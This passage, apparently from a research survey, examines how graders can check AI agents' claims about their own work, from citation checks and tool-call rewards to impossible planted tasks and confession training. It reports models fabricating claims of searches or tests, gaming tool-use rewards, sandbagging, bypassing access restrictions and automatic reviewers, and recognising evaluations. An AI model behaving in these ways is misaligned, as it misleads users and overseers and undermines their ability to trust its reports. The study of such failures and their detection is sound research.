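A grader can judge statements such as "I considered the alternatives" or "I went over this twice" only by how plausible they sound. Rewarding them is probably worse than ignoring them, because a model can easily write them whether or not they are true. It is better to score a step only when something other than its wording can show that it is wrong. A grader can check a line of algebra from the algebra itself. To check a claim about a source, the grader needs the retrieved passage as well as the reasoning, as *PRO-Step* (2026) argues for models that search.

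## Feedback on the record of actions and sources

Raters can check a claim about a source much more easily when they can see the passage, and researchers began showing them such passages in 2021. For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only browser and had it save quotations from the pages it read. Raters saw these quotations beside the two answers they were comparing. In 56% of comparisons, they preferred the best model's answer to one that a person had written using the same browser.

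*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that copied its quotations word for word from a document and so couldn't invent them. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Answers met both criteria for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for a longer explanation. When the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

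In both projects the model chose the evidence that raters saw. Nakano and colleagues warned that this rewards a model for picking quotations that raters will find convincing, even if those quotations don't fairly represent the evidence. If a model reads three pages and two disagree with its answer, it can quote only the third. A quotation also can't confirm a statement like "I ran the tests", so the grader needs the rest of the trace to check it.

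### Checking an answer claim by claim

In trace-grounded feedback, the grader picks out each statement in the final text about the work done, finds the tool call that would make it true, compares the statement with what the tool returned, and turns the comparisons into a score.

Suppose the model in the rents example makes four claims: "I opened the statistics office's pay bulletin, which says that pay 'rose 27 percent over the decade'. My script's tests pass, and it shows that rents rose 8.7% relative to wages." (Rents rose 38% and pay rose 27%, and 1.38/1.27 is about 1.087.)

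| Claim | What the trace contains | Program's verdict | Question for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the bulletin | A fetch of that address, which returned a page of text | True | Was this a sensible page to open? |
| The bulletin says pay "rose 27 percent over the decade" | Those exact words in the returned text | True | Does the sentence refer to this city? |
| The tests pass | A test run with a return code of 0, then an edit to the script | Not shown | Do the tests cover the calculation? |
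| Rents rose 8.7% relative to wages | Script output of 1.0866 | True | Is this the right comparison? |

The program accepts three of the four claims. It rejects the claim about the tests because the model changed the script after running them, so the new version is untested. A rule that only looked for a test command with a return code of 0 would have accepted the claim, so the program also has to check the order of events.

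The program can't detect that the bulletin covers the whole country while the user asked about one city. Detecting this requires reading the passage and the question together, which an AI judge usually does in training. If the judge catches the mismatch, two of the four claims remain. The quotation is real and the model opened the page, but the page doesn't support the point.

If the log is complete and the grader finds no matching tool call, the statement reports a fabricated action. But if a model hands its searches to a helper agent and the developer logs only the main agent, the log is incomplete, and a true statement about searching looks false.

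The last step, scoring, can create bad incentives. Rewarding every confirmed statement encourages a model to list trivial actions, or to perform them just to list them. If false statements are penalized but true ones earn nothing, the model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning its work at all. The second outcome seems better because it leaves the user uninformed but not misled.

### Paying for new evidence

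Most recent training methods that use the trace reward good research but not the model's description of it. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that writes research reports using tools to search the web and read pages. Each training question came with a rubric listing what a good report should cover. If only the finished report earns a reward, every search behind a good report gets the same credit, including the useless ones.

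Dr.Credit adds a reward for each page. An AI judge reads what the page returned and decides, for each item *k* in the rubric, how much support it adds to what earlier pages had already established. The judge gives 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial support and 0.5 for valuable new evidence. The credit for opening a page at turn *t* is the total, capped at 1:

$$c_t = \min\Big(1,\; \sum_k g_{t,k}\Big)$$

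For the rents question, a page with the rent figures might earn 0.5, a second page with the same figures 0, and a page with the wage figures 0.5. A search earns credit through the pages the agent later opens from its results, plus 0.1 for each rubric item supported by the snippet of an unopened result.

The researchers trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same questions. The copy rewarded only for its reports averaged 58.2 points across four benchmarks, and the copy with the added credit averaged 61.7. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.0 with the same tools. The copy with the added credit learned to finish its research in fewer turns, and its training took 14.9% less time despite the extra judging.

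In a further test on three of the benchmarks, removing the page credit lowered performance by 3.5 points, and keeping it but hiding the earlier pages from the judge lowered performance by 3.0. This suggests that rewarding relevant pages contributed about half a point of the gain, and that the rest came from rewarding only information the agent didn't already have.

*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) trains a model to write its research plan as a graph that connects searches to intermediate summaries and the summaries to the final answer. One stage of training rewards the plan, and a later stage rewards the model for carrying it out and writing the answer. The trained model beat comparable open models by 5.1 to 8.0 points on long-form benchmarks.

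Parts of this reward measure the appearance of research. A plan with *k* searches earns a breadth score of 1 − 1/*k*, so two searches score 0.5 and ten score 0.9, regardless of what they find. Another part measures the fraction of words in each summary that reappear in the final answer. Hussain and colleagues offset the breadth score by rewarding searches for being relevant and different from one another, and a judge scores the final answer against a rubric. But a policy could still raise the breadth score with varied searches whose results it barely uses.

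### When the code runs and the result is wrong

A return code of 0 shows only that a program finished without crashing, though users tend to assume much more. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from data analysis. An agent reported that it had drawn a map of deforestation risk with a pink zone extending 5.5 km around some proposed roads. The code ran and saved an image without that zone, but an existing step-level reward model marked the step correct.

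The existing reward models also made the opposite mistake by treating errors as serious failures when they were an ordinary part of finding out what is in a file. For example, an agent that opens an unfamiliar file may guess a column name, get an error and learn the right name from it. In a pilot test, three of these models were no better than a simple majority vote at choosing among an agent's solutions.

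Qiu and colleagues built a reward model called DataPRM that can run its own code in the agent's working environment to inspect intermediate results when the log isn't enough to judge a step. It gives each step one of three verdicts instead of two, so that an error the agent can recover from doesn't count as a wrong step. Using DataPRM to choose among several solutions improved results by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and by 11.28% on DABStep. Training with DataPRM as a reward also produced better data-analysis agents than training with a reward for final results alone.

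This is a stronger check than comparing an answer with its log. A grader with DataPRM's access could have run the revenue workflow that Anthropic's model called "verified end-to-end".

### Calls that a program can score

Some tool calls can be scored without a judge. *ARCHER* (2026) trains small models to use a calculator and gives up to 1 point for how they use it. If a problem needs the calculator, the model gets 0.2 for calling it, 0.2 if a result comes back, and up to 0.6 for results that match a rerun of the same calculations. If the problem doesn't need the calculator, the model gets 1 point for not calling it and 0.8 for calling it.

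None of these parts tests whether the calculation was relevant. Adding 1 and 1 could apparently earn the same credit as the sum the problem called for. The main reward, for a correct answer, has to discourage irrelevant calculations.

Longer tasks can often be done correctly in more than one way. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that an agent can make two independent lookups in either order, so a program that requires a reference sequence would penalize good work. Its reward combines a comparison with the reference calls and a comparison of the final database state, then subtracts a penalty for length. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) uses a trained reward model to score the whole trace, but only when the final answer is correct.

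All these projects report gains in accuracy or in the quality of reports. These gains make it plausible that trace-grounded rewards can improve the work itself, but they don't show that the trained agents describe their work more truthfully. Showing that would require counting false claims before and after training.

### Measurements that nobody has trained on

Two projects from 2026 come closer to checking the claims themselves, though only to evaluate models. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score a research agent's whole trace for efficiency and for the quality of its reasoning. Part of the score measures how well the cited evidence supports the answer. The method splits the answer into *N* claims, and a language model estimates the probability $P_i$ that the evidence cited for claim *i* establishes it. The score is the geometric mean:

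$$G = (P_1 \times P_2 \times \cdots \times P_N)^{1/N}$$

If three claims have a probability of 0.95 and a fourth has 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.72 and the geometric mean is 0.30. With the geometric mean, a model therefore can't hide one invented claim among many sound ones, as it could with the ordinary average. The drawback is that the overall score is zero unless the final answer matches a known correct answer, which open-ended questions often don't have.

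Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, argues that every claim should come with a receipt, meaning a pointer to the specific evidence behind it. A receipt does not explain why the model made the claim. Sánchez had models from six leading companies answer 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents. Accuracy fell by 4.1 to 17.8 percentage points when the relevant documents were mixed in with the rest of the collection.

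Sánchez audited the study's automatic grader and found that several of the study's conclusions depend on it. The case for receipts also rests partly on one documented incident, in which a model combined accurate tables with fabricated explanations. Sánchez leaves open whether training on audited traces would improve agents. Neither project trained a model on the scores it produced, so it isn't known what a policy would learn from them or how it would exploit them.

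### The browser as a calculator

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which in some conversations used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking. It arose because training rewarded the model for using the tool rather than for achieving the tool's purpose.

A training error rewarded superficial use of the web tool, according to Williams, Raymond and Carroll's OpenAI post *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (December 2025). The resulting behavior made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior in deployment. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that no other misaligned behavior it measured in the GPT-5 models was as frequent.

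A calculation would be an easy way to collect this reward, because it always returns a result and leaves the model nothing to read. It may also have helped the model avoid citing sources, since OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

GPT-5.1's log contained a real, successful call to the right tool, the browser, but the call was a request to divide 1.38 by 1.27. Anyone who only counted browser calls would have concluded that the model was doing its research. A program could have caught the behavior by comparing the request with the statement "I searched for recent figures" and finding that they didn't match. The trace therefore contained the necessary evidence, but the reward was based on the wrong part of it.

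OpenAI could also have caught the behavior before release. When Williams and colleagues later replayed old conversations with GPT-5.1, their automatic audit identified it as new. They caution against concluding much from this, since it is a single case and the behavior is fairly common. The behavior also continued in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, as the rates given earlier show.

### What happens when calls earn points

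Several smaller experiments have produced actions for show under more controlled conditions. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained an agent to use chemistry tools and, in one version, rewarded it for making the calls in a reference solution without penalizing any others. The agent made 98% of the right calls, but it averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions, and half of its calls were repeats. In 97% of cases it reached its call limit without ever answering. Adding a reward term for precision, the share of its calls that were right, brought the average number of calls to within 0.1 of the reference.

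A bonus for successful tool use can make agents use tools more without making their answers much more accurate. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), agents that reason about images received this bonus on top of the reward for a correct answer. The share of attempts with a tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy barely improved.

A reward meant to discourage wasteful tool calls can discourage all of them. In *S1-VL* (2026), an early version of the reward gave full marks for tool use to a model that made no calls, and the model learned never to use its tools. The revised version gives full marks for exactly one call and a lower score for more than one. This stopped the model from abandoning its tools, but it also rewards a single call whether or not the problem needs one.

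*ASTRA* (2026) tries to balance the two pressures. If a task has *n* parts and the agent solves *m* of them with *c* calls, its recall is *m*/*n* and its precision is *m*/*c*. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n + c}$$

Under the combined reward, an agent that solves all four parts of a task in four calls scores 1. An agent that solves all four in twelve calls scores 0.5, and one that solves a single part in one call and stops scores 0.4. Precision alone would give that last agent a perfect score, and agents trained on precision alone cut their calls sharply. Training with the combined reward was stable.

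The better designs base the reward on what a tool call achieved, such as solving part of the task or finding a fact the model didn't have. The model then gains nothing by making calls for show.

### Pages fetched but not used

A model can open the right page, quote it accurately and still have taken its answer from memory. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The model generates a statement first, then attaches a source that agrees with it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. Both the quotation check and the judge's check would pass such a citation, because the page exists and supports the claim.

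In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to train agents out of what they call tool-call hacking, which is making tool calls and then reasoning without depending on the results. Their agent must begin each step by declaring whether the last results were helpful and, if so, listing the ID numbers of the passages it relied on. A program checks that the numbers exist, and an AI judge scores whether the cited passages support the final answer.

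The software also alters the evidence. If the model declared some passages helpful, the software replaces them with unrelated text and measures the probability of the same declaration again. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, for example, the model earns a reward of 0.7. If the model declared the results unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage written by another language model and rewards a rise in the probability.

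Across seven sets of questions, an AI judge scored the trained agent 4.2 to 10.6 points higher than one trained with the same tools and ordinary rewards. The trained agent had first imitated research traces written by GPT-5, which may account for part of the margin, though an agent trained only by imitation scored much lower than either. Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt the trained agent less, lowering its score on a set of biomedical questions by 1.7 points, compared with 7.1 for an agent trained with ordinary rewards.

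The tampering measures only whether the model's assessment of a page changes with its content, so a model could learn to recognize useful pages and still answer from memory. The inserted passages also need not be true, and rewarding a model for taking them seriously might make it easier to mislead.

It would be more informative to change the page and see whether the answer changes, as suggested earlier, but the replacement has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the model would answer that wages rose 27% even without the bulletin, but opens it to check the figure. Replacing the bulletin with a page about football won't change the answer, even though the model really was checking. A better test is to replace it with a bulletin that gives 19%. A model that was checking should change its answer or mention the conflict. If it still reports 27% as confirmed, it didn't check the figure against the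 page. This test requires running part of the task again, so a developer could do it only for a sample of answers.

### When a real check looks like waste

Unnecessary tool calls waste money and time, so developers have good reason to discourage them. They can also be hard to notice, because a model may search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced unnecessary searches. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, and they added a meaningless tag that looked like a web index number to every factual question. When they later added the tag to grade-school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag.

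The agent formed the habit only with a tool it had learned to use well. It got steadily better at searching during training but hardly improved at mathematics, and similar tags that hinted at code rarely led it to use code unnecessarily. So agents may pick up more of these habits as they become more capable.

Yang and colleagues removed the effect with an AI judge that subtracted half a point for each unnecessary call. Searches on the tagged problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy didn't drop. However, the definition of "unnecessary" is a problem for hidden work. A call counts as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it. By that standard, looking up a figure the model already remembers correctly is unnecessary, and two such lookups cancel the whole reward for a right answer, so this reward would train a model not to check.

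Several of the other designs also tend to penalize verification or leave it unrewarded. Under ASTRA's formula, an agent that solves four parts in four calls scores 1, but one more call to verify its work lowers the score to 0.89. Dr.Credit's judge gives no credit for a page that only confirms an earlier one, unless the judge treats confirmation as a new kind of support. TRACE measures the gain from each result by how much closer it comes to the correct answer than anything before it, so a second source that agrees with the first adds nothing.

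Each of these rules is a sensible way to stop padding, but together they lower the reward for checking three sources without lowering the reward for writing "I checked three sources". Every penalty on a confirming call therefore raises the share *q* of answers that a developer has to audit. A developer who wants models to check their answers probably has to say so in the rubric, for instance by asking for two independent sources on any figure that matters, and then reward the model for consulting the second one.

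The number of tool calls is a poor guide to waste. When Sánchez mixed the relevant documents in with others, the six models made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many calls on the same questions, and each correct answer cost 1.6 to 7.0 times as much. For Anthropic's Fable 5, that cost rose from 12 cents to 82. The models needed many of the extra calls to find the evidence.

### Long traces and judges who err

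Williams and colleagues note that an agent's work on one request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Checking most claims about that work does not require a judge to read the whole log. A program can search a very long log for one address or one test command almost instantly, and a judge deciding whether a page supports a sentence needs only the page and the sentence.

Claims that something is absent are harder to grade because no single tool call makes them true or false. A model may accurately report "I found no other errors" after a search that was far too narrow, as in Anthropic's case of the model that watched a software release and looked for only one kind of error. The grader has to work out what a thorough search would have covered, compare that with everything the model did, and perhaps run its own searches.

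Mere activity can also fool a judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward in which an AI judge assesses whether an agent kept fixing its code and trying again. An agent can satisfy that judge by running the same test command repeatedly, one of several "ritualistic behaviors" that the reward might teach. To counter this, a set of programs checks for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks. The programs subtract a point for a step that breaks a rule and never add one, so the agent can't earn reward by gaming them.

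Ordinary mistakes add up as well. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a true claim only 1% of the time, independently for each claim. A truthful answer with 20 claims about its work then has a chance of

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

of losing points for a falsehood it doesn't contain. An answer with two such claims has a 2% chance. If true claims earn nothing and false ones cost points, a model trained against this judge would learn to describe less of its work, however honestly it had been describing it. Developers can reduce the damage by using a program wherever one will do and by sending a rejected claim to a second judge before the penalty counts.

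## Rewarding models for admitting what they did not do

Developers can remove a tool during a test to expose false claims, and they can also remove one during training to reward honest claims. OpenAI trained GPT-5 thinking this way, giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

The researchers planted three kinds of obstacle, all taken from situations where earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive. Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that the model lacked, or were too large. In tasks that required a tool such as a browser, they disabled the tool or made it return error codes. They also removed important content from users' requests, such as an image the user was asking about.

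The earlier calculation of what a false claim earns shows why this should work. A false claim scored 3 when the rater believed it with probability 0.9, an admission scored 0, and a false claim that someone checked scored −6. Suppose a needed tool is missing in some training tasks, and the developer removed it deliberately in a share *m* of those tasks. If the model can't tell which ones, a false claim earns on average

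$$3(1-m) - 6m = 3 - 9m$$

This falls below 0 once *m* is more than one third. The threshold is the same as for auditing answers, but nobody has to open a log. If the developer also awards 4 points for each admission on a planted task, the threshold drops to 3/13, or about 23%. Both thresholds hold only if the model cannot recognize the planted tasks. If it can, it will do best by admitting failure on those tasks and bluffing on all the others.

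### GPT-5 compared with o3

The first three rows below give the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive. The last row gives the share of questions that a model should have declined to answer but didn't.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Missing images | 87% | 9% | 90% |
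| Unanswerable questions (AbstentionBench) | 56% | 47% | 16% |

These are large improvements, but the two models differ in much more than this training. For instance, OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to browse better and make fewer factual errors. To find out how much the impossible tasks contributed, OpenAI would have to train a second copy of GPT-5 without them.

The improvement is also much smaller on AbstentionBench, the test that least resembles the training. Outside researchers designed it, and its questions are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer, while the first three tests use the same kinds of obstacle that were planted in training. This suggests the honesty carried over only in part, although spotting a false premise is also a different skill from noticing that a browser has returned an error.

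Real traffic is a better test of how models handle obstacles that nobody planted. GPT-5 thinking's lower rate of flagged deception in that traffic is encouraging, though other differences between the models could also explain it.

### The tests and real use move apart

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared GPT-5.2 thinking with GPT-5.1 thinking on similar tests, and some scores got much worse.

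| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception in ChatGPT | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI traced part of the problem with images to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave an obedient model no room to mention that the image is missing. The experiments on failed tools showed how much that matters. But the rate also rose by 20 points with the lenient format, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

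The coding result is less worrying than it looks. In some tasks, the request didn't match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing codebase. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt at the request.

Meanwhile, deception in real traffic fell by almost four fifths from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Much of that fall may be unrelated to admitting failure, because calculator hacking, GPT-5.1's most common form of deception, was rare in GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 therefore looked less honest than GPT-5.1 on the planted obstacles but more honest in real traffic, and a developer who checked only one of the two would have missed the disagreement.

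OpenAI found that, at maximum reasoning effort, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. When the search tool was missing, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without the instructions against deception that it normally includes in its products. It attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading, so the improvement can't be credited to impossible tasks alone.

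OpenAI built two further tests after Astra had finished training, which makes them better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar obstacles. In one, a warning or access restriction blocks the model. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. In the other, an automatic reviewer refuses to let the model run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of attempts, and Astra never did. Both tests measure whether a model respects a barrier, but a model could do so and still describe its work falsely.

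Astra may also recognize many tests as tests. Apollo Research found that, at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. This is a serious problem for training on planted obstacles. If a tool looks deliberately broken, a reward-seeking model can infer that the grader already knows the truth, which it couldn't infer from a tool that fails in ordinary use.

### When giving up pays too well

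None of the four scores for GPT-5 would get worse if the model gave up on tasks it could have done, and a model that refused everything would look perfectly honest. The coding, browsing and image tests contain only tasks with an obstacle, and the AbstentionBench score OpenAI reports excludes questions that have an answer.

How tempting this is depends on how the developer pays for admissions. Suppose solving a task earns 1, admitting failure earns *a*, and making an attempt costs *c*, perhaps through a penalty on long traces. The model puts the chance that the task is possible at *s*, and solves every possible task it attempts. If every admission earns *a*, giving up at once earns *a*, while trying first and admitting any failure afterwards earns

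$$s + (1-s)\,a - c$$

Trying is then better only if *s*, the chance that the task is possible, exceeds *c*/(1 − *a*). If *c* is 0.1, this threshold is 20% when *a* is 0.5 and 50% when *a* is 0.8.

A developer who built the obstacles can do better by rewarding only admissions on tasks that are impossible. Giving up at once then earns (1 − *s*)*a*, and trying is better whenever *s* exceeds *c*, however large *a* is. But this requires a mixture of possible and impossible tasks that look alike. It doesn't work for failures the developer merely observes, because the developer often can't tell an impossible task from a hard one.

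Models do give up early in some conditions. In *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, a model abandoned tasks sooner when they looked harder, often without attempting them, while its rate of cheating didn't detectably change. Mentioning that progress could earn partial credit turned a large share of the abandoned runs into real attempts, though none of them finished. This fits the calculation, since partial credit makes an attempt worth more, but it doesn't show that honesty training caused the model to give up early.

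A little evidence points in the other direction. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises with a planted shortcut that lay outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in more than half of its attempts and solved 0.3% of the exercises legitimately. Astra never attacked the shortcut and solved 1.3%. Astra is also the more capable model, but it evidently kept trying to solve the exercises.

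Rewarding admissions also doesn't help when a model wrongly believes it has finished, because the model doesn't know it has anything to admit. In *Why do models task game?*, Singh, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2026) ask whether models that falsely claim to have completed a task are pursuing something other than the user's goal, following a crude rule of thumb, or making an honest mistake.

### A second report with its own reward

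Planting obstacles covers only the failures a developer thought of. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that could apply to any task. After the model answers, the developer's system prompts it for a second report, called a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, assesses whether it followed each, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

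A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty: whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered. That score has no effect on the reward for the answer. If *y* is the answer to request *x* and *c* is the confession, each training update has roughly the form

$$A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;+\; H(c)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

The symbol ∇ log π stands for the change to the model that would make a text more likely. *A* measures how well the answer scored compared with the average, and *H* does the same for the confession. A model that cheats and admits it keeps the full reward for the answer and earns another for the admission. Because *H* multiplies only the second term, the training doesn't directly reward the model for cheating just so that it has something easy to confess.

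In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model noted that exact counts were hard to ensure and decided to approximate them. It then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which suggests careful counting, much as "I checked three sources" suggests careful research. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts.

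### Missed and false confessions

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 thinking to confess, using relatively little data and computation, and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those with nothing to confess, so it doesn't show on its own how often the model confessed when it misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in only 5% of cases, for example, it confessed in just 12% of those.

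*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, breaks down the results of five tests for hallucination, meaning invented facts:

| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These percentages add up to only 95.3%, so some responses are unaccounted for. Among those that are accounted for, the model failed to confess to about 7% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. Hallucination may also be an easy case for confession. In 11 of the 12 tests in the research, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehavior.

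False confessions would matter more in ordinary use, where misbehavior is rarer. If 2% of answers contained something to confess and the rates above still held, only about one confession in twelve would be true. A user who saw them all would soon stop reading them, though a developer could still use them to choose which traces to examine first.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because it seldom accused itself even before training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that the misbehavior had made it fail a particular objective, and less likely to say it was unsure.

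### Can the judge tell a true confession from a false one?

A model that can fool the grader of its answers might also fool the grader of its confessions. OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge to grade both. The judge was bad at counting words, so the model learned to fool it with labels like those in the chef's letter, and the judge caught fewer and fewer bad answers. The confessions still became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

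Barak and colleagues explain this with a hard programming problem. If an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, training favors the trick. The model can then deny the trick, again with a 50% chance of success, or show exactly how it worked. Showing how it worked is the better choice if it convinces the judge more than half the time, which it should, since checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching an answer for any possible fault.

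This argument is strong when the fault is visible in the answer, but weaker when the work is hidden. If the model confesses that a sentence has the wrong number of words, even a poor judge can count the words in that sentence. But the model behind answer B could confess that it opened no pages, or insist that it opened three. OpenAI's judge received the request, the response and the confession, but not the chain of thought. If a judge can't see the tool calls either, it can't check either statement and will reward whichever it finds more believable. Lang and colleagues described the same problem with judging answers.

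Giving the judge the trace would solve this case, since the judge could almost instantly confirm an admission that the model opened no pages. But then the developer could also penalize the false claim in the answer directly. Confessions are most useful when a fault takes a lot of work to find but little to confirm, as when the model reports a narrow search as a thorough one.

Critics of the method say a model might confess to something minor and leave out something serious. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the admission of a subtle cheat and marking it as inaccurate, but only a 0.5% chance of noticing the cheat if the model stays silent. Silence then scores better unless the penalty for a discovered omission is more than ten times the penalty for a misunderstood admission. Developers can raise that penalty or give the judge more computing time, and a model that can't predict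 exactly what the judge will notice has some reason to admit everything. None of this helps much against a cheat that the judge has almost no chance of finding.

### What a model knows about its own work

OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized that it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model was rarely trying to deceive, but a missed confession still misleads anyone relying on the model's report. If a model has lost track of which checks it ran, rewarding honesty can't recover that information.

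The request for a confession also has to come while the reasoning behind the answer is still available to the model. That reasoning was no longer available to o3 when users asked it to explain its earlier answers. Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can draw on all the internal reasoning behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. OpenAI showed that confessions work even when the model answers without a chain of thought.

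Models also admit what they did more readily than why they did it. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Training appeared to make confessions worse on this test. Most failures were borderline cases where the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay under the limit. This is a smaller problem for hidden work, because a user mainly needs to know that the model didn't open the sources.

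A confession's fixed format may also miss faults that nobody thought to ask about, which a chain of thought can reveal. Barak and colleagues found that a monitor often did worse when given the confession instead of the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a confession about broken instructions isn't designed to reveal.

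### Asking for a report without training for it

A developer could skip the training and ask for a report alongside each answer. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 invented logs of an agent's work. In each log, the agent makes a query and then a broader one, which the tool accepts but never answers. The user then asks a question that only the broader query could answer. The model had to reply and add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

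In 71 of the 100 records, the model declared that nothing remained open. It mentioned the missing result in 29, compared with 5 when the record had no section for unresolved items. A second run gave almost the same figures, and Rocchia compared its records with the model's answers. In 30 cases both the record and the answer disclosed the gap, and in the other 70 neither did, so a reader would have learned nothing from the record that wasn't already in the answer.

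When asked directly whether any call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs in a preliminary check, so it could detect the problem. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the request, without asking for a record, reduced the number of answers that didn't mention the missing data from 73 to 9. Most of the other answers mentioned it as a caveat but still used the outdated result.

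This result doesn't refute confession training. Rocchia's model wrote the record together with the answer, wasn't trained to write one, and earned no separate reward for it, and any of these differences could explain the result. The experiment also covers only one model and one scenario, and Rocchia designed the record's format for his own tool. But it shows that a declaration of "nothing unresolved" is very weak evidence when the model hasn't been trained to make one. A program could have rejected all the false declarations by checking the log for a call without a result.

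### Does honesty about small things spread?

Unlike planted obstacles, confession training doesn't require developers to give the judge the truth in advance, so they can ask for confessions throughout ordinary training. Barak and colleagues hope this will stop models from learning to be honest only in situations that look like safety tests. They had not yet tried it on a large scale.

There is also evidence that training a model to be honest in one narrow setting can make it more honest in others. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit its mistakes on factual questions. They then gave it tasks with a hidden objective, pressed it to keep the objective secret, and questioned it. Its answers exposed hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0.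 The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details.

A model can easily find and repeat a hidden objective written into its prompt, though, whereas a skipped check leaves no text for it to read. *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* uses a setting further from the original training, in which the model is a tutor with a secret aim, such as extracting the user's email address. As the title indicates, honesty carried over better from off-policy examples, meaning text that the model had not generated itself. If this holds more widely, developers could teach models to admit faults using examples of misbehavior that those models did not produce.

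Honesty training could also change the answers, for better or worse, because the same network writes both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that stays switched off while the model answers. Training the reporter therefore can't make the answers worse or more honest, and a user who never sees the report would still read the false claim that the model had checked three sources.
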